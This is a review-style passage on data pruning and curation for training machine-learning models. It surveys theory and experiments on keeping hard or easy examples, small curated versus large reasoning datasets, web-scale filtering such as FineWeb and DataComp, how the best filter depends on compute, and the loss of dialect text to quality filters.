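Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, drop the assumption that the labels are correct. Their theory uses three sets of weights, one to generate the true answers, one to label the training data and one to select which examples to discard.

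1. An example is a list of random numbers. The true answer is yes or no, depending on the sign of a weighted sum of them.
2. A labeller, which the paper calls the generator, labels n examples using its own weights. Its quality, ρ, is the cosine of the angle between its weights and the true ones. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.
3. A pruner with a third set of weights, of quality ρ*, measures how far each example lies from its own boundary. The "keep hard" rule keeps examples within a certain distance, and "keep easy" keeps those beyond it. A stricter version also discards any example whose label differs from the one the pruner would give.
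4. A linear model trains on the remaining examples and faces a test with true labels.

The labeller's share of wrong answers is

error = arccos(ρ) / π

Here arccos(ρ) is the angle between the two sets of weights, in radians. Two straight boundaries that cross disagree only in the two wedges between them, which make up angle/180 of the full circle when the angle is in degrees. For ρ = 0.9 the angle is 25.8 degrees and the error is 25.8/180, or 14.4%. A ρ of 0.99 gives 4.5%, and a ρ of 0 gives 50%, the same as guessing. Replacing ρ with ρ* gives the pruner's error.

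The labeller's mistakes lie between the two boundaries, so they are concentrated among the hard examples. The table, calculated from the paper's assumptions, shows this for a labeller with ρ = 0.9 and a perfect pruner.

| Examples, sorted by distance from the true boundary | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| Hardest fifth | 40% |
| Next fifth | 22% |
| Middle fifth | 8% |
| Next fifth | 2% |
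| Easiest fifth | 0.1% |

Because this labeller's mistakes are systematic, a model trained on unlimited examples from it would learn its boundary and its 14.4% error. If a pruner keeps the hardest fifth of this pool, 40% of the labels it keeps are wrong. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that, when an excellent pruner keeps a fixed number of examples from a plentiful supply, the best rule is "keep hard" if the labeller is also excellent and "keep easy" if the labeller is imperfect.

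Discarding correctly labelled examples can help, partly because of how the linear model learns. It minimises the squared difference between its total and the label, which is +1 or −1, so for an example labelled +1 it penalises a correct total of 3 as much as an incorrect total of −1. Easy examples therefore distort the fit. With a perfect labeller, a perfect pruner and far more examples than features, training on the hardest fifth gives about a quarter of the error of training on everything. A learner that handled easy examples better would gain less from discarding them.

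The paper's simulations compare "keep hard" with random pruning in four situations.

| | Few examples | Plentiful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong labeller (ρ = 1) | Full set is best | Small set of hard examples is best |
| Weak labeller (ρ below 1) | Full set is best | Full set is best |

Pruning beat the full set only when data was abundant and the labeller was strong. The comparison left out "keep easy", so a set of easy examples might still beat the full set when the labeller is weak. The stated settings for the strong labeller also contradict each other. A labeller with ρ = 1 has the same direction as the truth, so the pruner must be equally well aligned with both, but the paper gives the pruner's alignment as 1 with the truth and 0.5 with the labeller. This may be a slip in the description, but it leaves unclear how good the pruner was in the one case where pruning won.

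Dohmatob and colleagues also tested the theory on ImageNet, using one network both to label the photographs and to rank them. As the theory predicts, "keep easy" worked better when that network had trained on 160,000 photographs, but "keep hard" worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million, nearly matching the results of training on the true labels. But the amount of data and the strength of the labeller rose together, so the test can't separate their effects.

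In another experiment, each new network trained on labels that the previous network had produced. Accuracy fell from round to round when the networks trained on every example, but held steady when they trained only on hard, valid ones.

### A thousand worked solutions or a million

Dohmatob and colleagues use their theory to explain two seemingly conflicting findings about mathematical reasoning. Both come from further training of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model with 32 billion weights, on questions with worked solutions written by a stronger model. The trained models were tested on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 questions for strong high-school students. The scores date from early 2025, and today's best models do far better.

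For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write a solution to each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the remaining 24,496, they drew questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions. These and 384 questions from sources they trusted made up s1K, a set of 1,000. They trained the same model on s1K and on several alternative sets, and tested each version on the AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions at doctoral level.

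| Training set | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7% | 54.6% |
| s1K | 50.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 58.1% |

Dohmatob and colleagues cite a different score for the curated set, s1K, of 56.7%, which puts it ahead of the full pool. To get that score, software made the model reason for longer during the test by adding the word "Wait" when it tried to stop and answer. Without this step, the curated set scored 50.0%, slightly below the pool. Each AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so the scores correspond to 17 correct answers for s1K with the extra reasoning, 15 without it, and 16 for the pool. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that the true difference is between 13 points in favour of s1K and 20 points in favour of the pool.

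The evidence therefore supports a tie between 1,000 examples and 59,000, not a win for the smaller set. The smaller set still greatly reduced training time, to 7 GPU hours from 394. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that 1,000 examples are enough because the model's very large pretraining dataset already contained a great deal of reasoning, and the extra training only activates the ability to reason that the model learned from it.

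Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report the contrary finding in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*. They trained the same Qwen model on randomly chosen sets of different sizes, with solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They also tested two models that another team had trained on larger sets. Twelve of the 30 test questions counted as hard. Each score averages at least eight attempts per question.

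| Training examples | All 30 questions | 12 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 45.0% | 11.5% |
| 1,000 | 55.7% | 28.4% |
| 2,000 | 59.6% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 66.7% | 52.1% |
| 114,000 (other team) | 64.2% | 47.9% |
| 1 million (other team) | 71.7% | 64.6% |

Dohmatob and colleagues reproduce the hard-question scores with small differences, giving 35.4% for 2,000 examples and 64.9% for a million. The only reversal in the hard-question scores, between 10,000 and 114,000 examples, is a difference of four correct answers out of 96 attempts, so it may well be chance. On four other questions, the models scored 0% or just above at every size.

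Dohmatob and colleagues argue that the base model is a strong labeller for most AIME questions, so a small set of hard examples is best on average. For the hardest questions it is a weak labeller, and more data is better. This explanation does not fit the experiments well. Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions, not the base model. The theory's stricter pruner also discards wrong labels, but a grading model judged only 53.6% of the s1K solutions correct.

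The supposed conflict also mostly disappears when one team does all the testing. In Sun and colleagues' results, more data helped on the full set of 30 questions as well as on the hard ones. The model trained on 114,000 examples, which scored 50.2% in Dohmatob and colleagues' table, scored 64.2% in this test. The s1 model scored 35.8%, and LIMO ("less is more"), a similar project that used about 800 examples, scored 53.8%.

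Improving the solutions raised the score more than choosing better questions did. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the solutions to the same 1,000 s1 questions, the score rose from 35.8% to 56.3%, a gain of 20.5 points. Increasing the training set from 1,000 random examples to a million raised the score by 16 points.

Sun and colleagues also built a curated set of about 1,000 questions that resembled the hard AIME questions as closely as possible. A model trained on it scored 33.6% on those hard questions, against 28.4% for one trained on a random 1,000. On their curve, that gain equals the gain from training on 1.4 to 1.7 times as much data, depending on which of their two figures for 2,000 examples is right. Even this comparison favours curation, because they chose the set using the test questions.

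### Three attempts in practice

According to *DCVLR Competition Results* (Elachqar, 2025), the baseline in the DCVLR contest described above was Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images, with no further training. The four teams that scored below it therefore chose training data that made the model worse.

In *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols* (2026), the winners, Shin, Buriek and colleagues, later tested what had worked. They had the model attempt each example in one source dataset 16 times and measured the example's difficulty by the number of correct answers. They then trained the model on different selections from that source.

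| Training set | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 38.4% |
| 250 at random | 47.0% |
| 1,000 at random | 47.5% |
| 10,000 at random | 46.7% |
| 1,000 easy examples (at least 15 of 16 correct) | 44.0% |
| 1,000 harder examples (at most 8 correct) | 49.1% |
| 1,000 very hard examples (at most 3 correct) | 47.2% |

Here, 1,000 curated examples beat 10,000 random ones from the same source by 2.4 points, though the larger set had only one training run. Every size also used the same recipe, including the number of training steps, so the 10,000 examples might have done better with longer training. Choosing harder examples added 1.6 points over a random 1,000. The other 9.1 points of the gain came from training on this source at all.

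Shin and colleagues chose the source because its embeddings were close to those of LiveXivTQA, a set of questions about academic papers, which they knew about in advance. LiveXivTQA makes up almost half of the contest's test. Their entry raised the model's accuracy on it from 56.8% to 74.5%, while accuracy on the rest of the test fell from about 21.7% to 20.2%. The difficulty scores carried over only partly to other models. The harder examples helped two of the three they tried and slightly hurt the third.

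In *IKS-Instruct*, Singaravelu, Muruganantham and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion weights to teach traditional Indian subjects such as Vedic arithmetic and recitation. Five other language models marked the answers out of 10. Models trained on the middle-sized dataset, with 13,882 question-and-answer pairs, scored highest at 6.39, compared with 6.33 for a later version with about 20,000 pairs and 6.12 for a carefully curated one with 7,130. The differences are small, and the versions also differ in other ways. For instance, the middle-sized set was about 61% Tamil, far more than the full collection.

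One possible cause is that curation removed too much of some topics. In the arithmetic section, 67% of the automatically generated demonstrations contained errors, so the curators discarded 71% of its 3,750 pairs, leaving about 57 for each of the 19 methods. Even if all 1,693 newly written pairs had gone to arithmetic, each method would have had about 146. Singaravelu and colleagues found that a technique needs roughly 200 to 500 good pairs before its answer quality stabilizes.

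The third case is about robots that learn by copying recorded demonstrations. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, trained a controller on the recordings, ran it 25 to 100 times, and estimated how strongly each demonstration had influenced the actions it took. A demonstration's score went up if those actions led to success and down if they led to failure. They then discarded the lowest-scoring demonstrations and retrained the controller. The results on three simulated tasks varied widely:

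- On Transport, a task for two robot arms, a version of the method that also scored the quality of each demonstration beat the published controller with less than a third of the 300 demonstrations.
- On Square, removing almost any demonstration made the controller worse.
- On Lift, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best result.

The largest gain came when conditions changed after training. A real robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf-like receptacle, and its dataset had twice as many demonstrations of sliding the bin as of picking it up. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked. The controller trained on the full dataset always slid the bin and always failed. After curation, it succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. More demonstrations in the same proportions would probably not have fixed this, but the curated controller also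 benefited from 25 trial runs under the new conditions.

The demonstrations that people rated highest were not always the most useful. On the simulated tasks, a rival method kept more of the highly rated demonstrations than CUPID did, but its controllers performed no better. Agia and colleagues suspect that curation helps most in complex tasks that need precision. They leave open how to choose the number of demonstrations to keep.

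## Filtering web-scale training data

Developers of large language models start with a much larger and lower-quality pool of data than the pruning experiments did. Common Crawl's copies of the web from before 2023 contain about 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Much of that text is advertising, menus, gibberish or duplicates of other pages. To remove it, developers write rules and train classifiers that discard pages in bulk. They test a filter by training a model on the text that remains.

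### From crawl to training set

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into FineWeb, an English dataset. They trained more than 70 models to test their choices. The steps were:

1. Extract the text. A crawled page is code in which the article sits among menus and notices. Models trained on text from an extraction program called trafilatura did clearly better than models trained on Common Crawl's ready-made text files, which kept too many menus.
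2. Apply basic rules. A blocklist removes adult sites, a language classifier keeps pages it scores at 0.65 or more for English, and other rules drop highly repetitive pages. About 36 trillion tokens remained.
3. Remove duplicates within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion.
4. Apply further rules, for instance dropping pages where few lines end in punctuation or most lines are very short. This left 15 trillion, the FineWeb dataset.
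5. Score each page with a classifier and keep the best. A classifier for educational value left 1.3 trillion tokens, which Penedo and colleagues released separately as FineWeb-Edu.

The third step finds near-copies among billions of pages without comparing every pair. Penedo and colleagues used MinHash, which turns every five-word sequence on a page into a seemingly random number with a hash function and keeps the smallest. The probability that two pages get the same smallest number equals the share of their sequences that they have in common. The program repeats this with 112 different hash functions, sorts the results into 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers in any group match. By calculation, this catches nearly all pairs that share 90% of their sequences, 77% of pairs that share 75%, and 5% of pairs that share half.

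Removing more duplicates did not always produce better training data. When Penedo and colleagues removed them across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest, only 4 trillion tokens were left, and the model trained on them hardly improved. This removed 90% of the text in one snapshot from 2013, and a model trained on the remaining 10% did worse than one trained on the removed part. Pages worth reading probably stay online from one crawl to the next, so text that appears in only one old crawl would be mostly junk.

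For the last step, Penedo and colleagues used a language model, Llama 3, to grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a model that needs much less compute to predict the grade from a page's embedding, and kept pages with a predicted grade of 3 or more. Running this second model over all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU hours.

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) found that an even simpler classifier, fastText, worked best. It adds up weights for words and pairs of words. They trained it to distinguish random web pages from a reference set of instructions with answers and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. They scored each filter by training a model on the pages it kept and measuring the model's accuracy on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Rules alone gave 27.5, and adding fastText gave 30.2.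 A classifier with embeddings as its features gave 27.2, and asking a language model about each page gave 28.6.

The choice of reference set mattered more than the type of classifier. With a larger model, the instructions and forum posts gave a score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 for Wikipedia. Human judgements of page quality were of limited use in finding good data. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) offers a partial explanation. This kind of classifier in effect gives most weight to the reference documents that are least like ordinary web pages, so the pages it selects may not resemble the reference set as a whole.

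In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied several of these filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from the 240-trillion-token pool.

| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Limit on repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| These and similar rules together | 13% |
| Rules, removal of duplicates and the fastText classifier | 2.1% |

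The last filter leaves 3.8 trillion tokens of the full pool, or 1.6%. This share is probably lower than for a smaller pool because larger pools contain more duplicates.

### Three controlled comparisons

DataPerf limits the number of training examples. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) argue that this is the wrong limit for web data, because developers can choose how much of a crawl to keep. Their benchmark instead fixes the size of the pool and the total number of training examples, counting repeats. A contestant who keeps half the pool trains the model on that half twice, and one who keeps a quarter trains it on that quarter four times.

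The pool contains 12.8 billion captioned images. The model, CLIP, learns to match images with their captions and can then sort images into categories given only the category names. Gadre and colleagues tested it on 38 datasets at four scales, using a larger model at the two largest. One filter in the table keeps the 30% of pairs whose image and caption match best according to an existing CLIP model. A stricter filter keeps only the pairs in that 30% whose images also resemble ImageNet's, about 11% of the pool.

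| Pairs in the pool | No filter | Best-matching 30% | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 0.132 | 0.173 | 0.144 |
| 128 million | 0.258 | 0.328 | 0.328 |
| 1.28 billion | 0.437 | 0.529 | 0.537 |
| 12.8 billion | 0.621 | 0.650 | 0.663 |

On ImageNet, the strict filter raised accuracy from 72.3% to 79.2% at the largest scale. This gain of 6.9 points overstates the filter's general benefit, because the filter selected images for their similarity to ImageNet. Across all 38 datasets, the gain was 4.2 points. Gadre and colleagues also included a random baseline, which DataPerf's speech task lacks. Random subsets of the pool always did worse as they got smaller, so the gain came from the choice of pairs, not from training on fewer pairs more often.

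DataComp-LM does the same for language models. Contestants filter a pool of web text, and the organisers' code trains a model of a fixed size, from 412 million to 6.9 billion weights, on a fixed number of tokens. With 138 billion tokens of Li and colleagues' filtered data, the largest model scored 44.1 on the 22 tasks. With FineWeb-Edu, it scored 38.7 after 138 billion tokens and 41.9 after 276 billion. If each doubling kept adding 3.2 points, the model would need about 445 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu to reach 44.1, an equivalent sample size 3.2 times as large. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the factor is a little over two.

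Penedo and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu with FineWeb by training a model of 1.7 billion weights on 350 billion tokens of each. FineWeb-Edu raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on Matrix, the next best dataset on that test, took 300 billion, about eight times as many. Much of the advantage probably comes from the filter's preference for school-level teaching material, which should help most with exam questions. Penedo and colleagues set the filter's cut-off at 3 partly to protect scores on HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations.

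### Later tests, 2025 and 2026

More recent work has tried to discard less good text. *FLUX* (2026) reports that standard rules for discarding whole documents cut a sample from 42.4 to 23.4 billion tokens and raised the model's average score from 41.76 to 44.24. Removing bad lines as well raised the score to 44.68 but left only 21.0 billion tokens. *FLUX* argues that this trade-off between score and amount of data is avoidable, because the usual rules discard good passages along with the noisy pages that contain them.

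*TBDFiltering* (2026) compares models trained from scratch on 172 billion tokens, chosen from web datasets either at random or by a new filter. Models trained on the filtered data did significantly better on eight tasks. The filter also beat the method behind FineWeb-Edu, but that comparison is inconclusive because the two used different language models to grade pages.

DataComp remains in use, but its pool consists of links to images and shrinks as links break. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) reports that only 11.49 million of the 12.8 million pairs in the smallest version could be downloaded. Scores from 2023 and 2026 are therefore not strictly comparable. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) uses the same version to test whether AI agents can do the filtering. The agents control only the choice of pairs.

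Two papers from May and June 2026 report one of the largest gains from curation. Both are by DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation and was testing its own pipeline. The company trained vision-language models, which answer questions about images, in three sizes of about one, two and four billion weights. It trained each size once on MAmmoTH-VL, a public collection of roughly 10 million examples, and once on its own curated version of that collection. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), the company's first paper on these models, reports that the two models in each pair had the same architecture and training procedure and were each trained on 25 billion tokens.

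The curated models also gave shorter answers, averaging about 30 to 40 tokens compared with almost 60. Short answers may be easier to mark as correct, so the second paper, *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), uses a regression on about a million answers to separate the effect of the data from that of length. At equal answer length on the same benchmark, the curated models were right 17.6 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 13.3 to 21.8). The gain was 16.7 points for the smallest model, 15.6 for the middle and 21.2 for the largest.

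These gains come from both filtering and new data, because the curated mixture also contains synthetic examples, some of them generated to teach particular skills. DatologyAI also took the formats of 11 of the benchmarks into account when designing the mixture. The two-billion-weight model gained 15.4 points on those benchmarks and 7.2 on the other nine.

Much of the 15.4-point gain comes from four tests in which the model has to locate objects in an image. The gain on the other seven tests is 4.8 points, which implies an average gain of about 34 points on these four. On tests of this kind, the largest model trained on uncurated data mostly failed to give its answer in a valid format. The 7.2-point gain is therefore a better guide to what the curated data would do for an unrelated task, and it is still large given that the model and the compute did not change.

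### Why the best filter depends on compute

In most of these comparisons, the model trains on a fixed amount of data. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) varied that amount in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, using DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs and a popular filter that keeps the best-matching 10%, or about 12.8 million. When the model trained on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filtered set beat the unfiltered pool by 7.5 points, averaged over 18 tests. Above about 450 million, the unfiltered pool did better. By then, training had used each filtered pair about 35 times, compared with three or four times for each pair in the unfiltered pool.

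A model learns less from an example each time it is repeated, because it has already learned most of what the example can teach. Goyal and colleagues describe this with the usual learning curve, floor + a/n^b, except that b shrinks by a constant factor with every pass through the data. They measured a starting b of 0.18 for the best tenth of the pool and 0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. After four passes, seeing a pair from the best tenth again helped the model less than seeing one from the fourth-best tenth for the first time.

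This invented example uses a simpler rule, in which each repeat of a page is worth half as much as the reading before it. A crawl has 100 million pages. The best 10 million are worth 1 unit each on first reading, the next 20 million are worth 0.4 each, and the other 70 million are worth about 0.17 each. The table shows the total value, in millions of units, that a model gets from three training sets.

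| Pages the model reads | Best 10 million | Best 30 million | All 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 50 million | 19.4 | 24 | 15 |
| 100 million | 20.0 | 32.3 | 30 |
| 200 million | 20.0 | 35.6 | 45 |

A model that reads 10 million pages should read only the best ones. At 50 million pages it has read each of the best pages five times, and their total value can never exceed 20, however often the model rereads them. The looser filter works best at 50 and 100 million pages, and no filter works best at 200 million. Goyal and colleagues found the same order in their fitted curves for ImageNet. Keeping the best tenth of the data worked best up to about 100 million pairs read, the best fifth between 100 and 350 million, and the best 30% beyond that.

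Returns from repeated text seem to diminish sooner for language models than returns from repeated images do for CLIP. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work in which the returns for language models diminished after about four passes. CLIP learns by comparing each image with many captions, so it compares a repeated pair with different examples each time.

This helps explain why strict filters looked so good in 2024. Li and colleagues found that keeping the top 10% of documents beat keeping 15% or 20%, but they trained their 6.9-billion-weight model on only 138 billion tokens from a pool of 7.85 trillion. Even the strictest setting left enough for roughly one pass. Llama 3's eight-billion-weight model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the equivalent of more than 11 passes through FineWeb-Edu.

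Mohri and colleagues asked whether language models need filtering at all. They drew samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the unfiltered crawl, applied the filters in the first table above to the smallest sample, and trained models of many sizes for as long as they kept improving. They then measured how well the models predicted three collections of cleaner text. With little compute, the unfiltered text was the worst choice. With models of 330 million weights or more and long enough training, it beat all five filtered versions. With the smallest model, which had 15 million weights, it showed no sign of beating most of them.

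Model size matters because a large model can learn junk without disturbing what it has learned from good text. Mohri and colleagues tested this by adding pages with their words in random order. These pages hurt a small model, but a model of 330 million weights eventually did better with most amounts of shuffled text than with none. Shuffling still leaves related words together, such as "France" and "Paris" in a sentence about France. But a model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn that false statement. In a small check on exam topics, pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

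For the whole crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that no filter would beat basic rules once training uses around 10^30 arithmetic operations. They put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10^26, a two-thousandth of that, and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030. The prediction extrapolates from pools at least 24,000 times smaller, so the exact threshold is very uncertain. For current training runs, the result supports loosening filters as compute budgets grow, but not abandoning them.

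### Dialects and languages that filters remove

The people who set a filter that keeps 2% of a crawl also decide whose writing a model learns from. Critics object that quality filters favour the standard language of educated people and remove text that is in dialects or smaller languages or about everyday subjects.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Data Caricatures* for African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. They ran a classifier over 12 public training collections to find documents likely to contain it.

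| Collection | Main filtering | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Light | 0.18% |
| C4 without its word blocklist | Rules | 0.11% |
| C4 | Rules and a blocklist of offensive words | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | Rules | 0.03% |
| DataComp-LM's filtered set | Rules and a quality classifier | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Rules and an educational classifier | 0.0009% |

These collections differ in more than their filters, so the two versions of C4 give the cleanest comparison. The blocklist removed about 8% of all documents, but 37% of those classified as African American Language. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters, and most were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American Language, especially in song lyrics and social media posts.

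The absolute shares are probably too high. Native speakers who checked a sample found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents, and many of the others were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. But the pattern also appears in another test, in which Penedo and colleagues found that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted tweets in African American English worse than one trained on FineWeb. The educational classifier also cut back pages on business, entertainment, travel and property. Languages other than English lose far more text, since the English filter alone removed 72% of the tokens in Mohri and colleagues' sample.

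Benchmark scores are weak evidence that filtered data gives better models, because the benchmarks consist largely of exam questions and contain hardly any dialect. A filter can therefore remove all dialect from the training data without lowering the score. Li and colleagues list fairness and multilingual ability among the areas their benchmark still needs to cover.

Developers can build filters for the writing that standard ones discard. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) presents a 41-billion-token collection of European Portuguese, with a pipeline designed for that variety. To check each filter, the researchers compared how well four language models predicted the documents it removed with how well they predicted 10,000 documents that passed. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tests quality classifiers in several languages.

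Such filters are still less useful when the text they keep must be repeated many times. In the multilingual experiments, each model read 103 billion tokens. The researchers had to repeat the Arabic text ten times when they kept only the best 10%, and five times when they kept 20%. In the other languages, no model read any text more than twice. A threshold chosen for English can therefore be too strict for a language with less text, even if the classifier judges both equally well.

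Loosening a filter lets in more text in a dialect, but not necessarily good text. Deas and colleagues estimate that more than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to generate and may reinforce harmful stereotypes. Some of the texts came from corporate social media accounts imitating the dialect. Their annotators agreed well on which texts a native speaker had written but hardly at all on which were stereotypical, so even a careful check by speakers would not settle every decision about which texts to keep.
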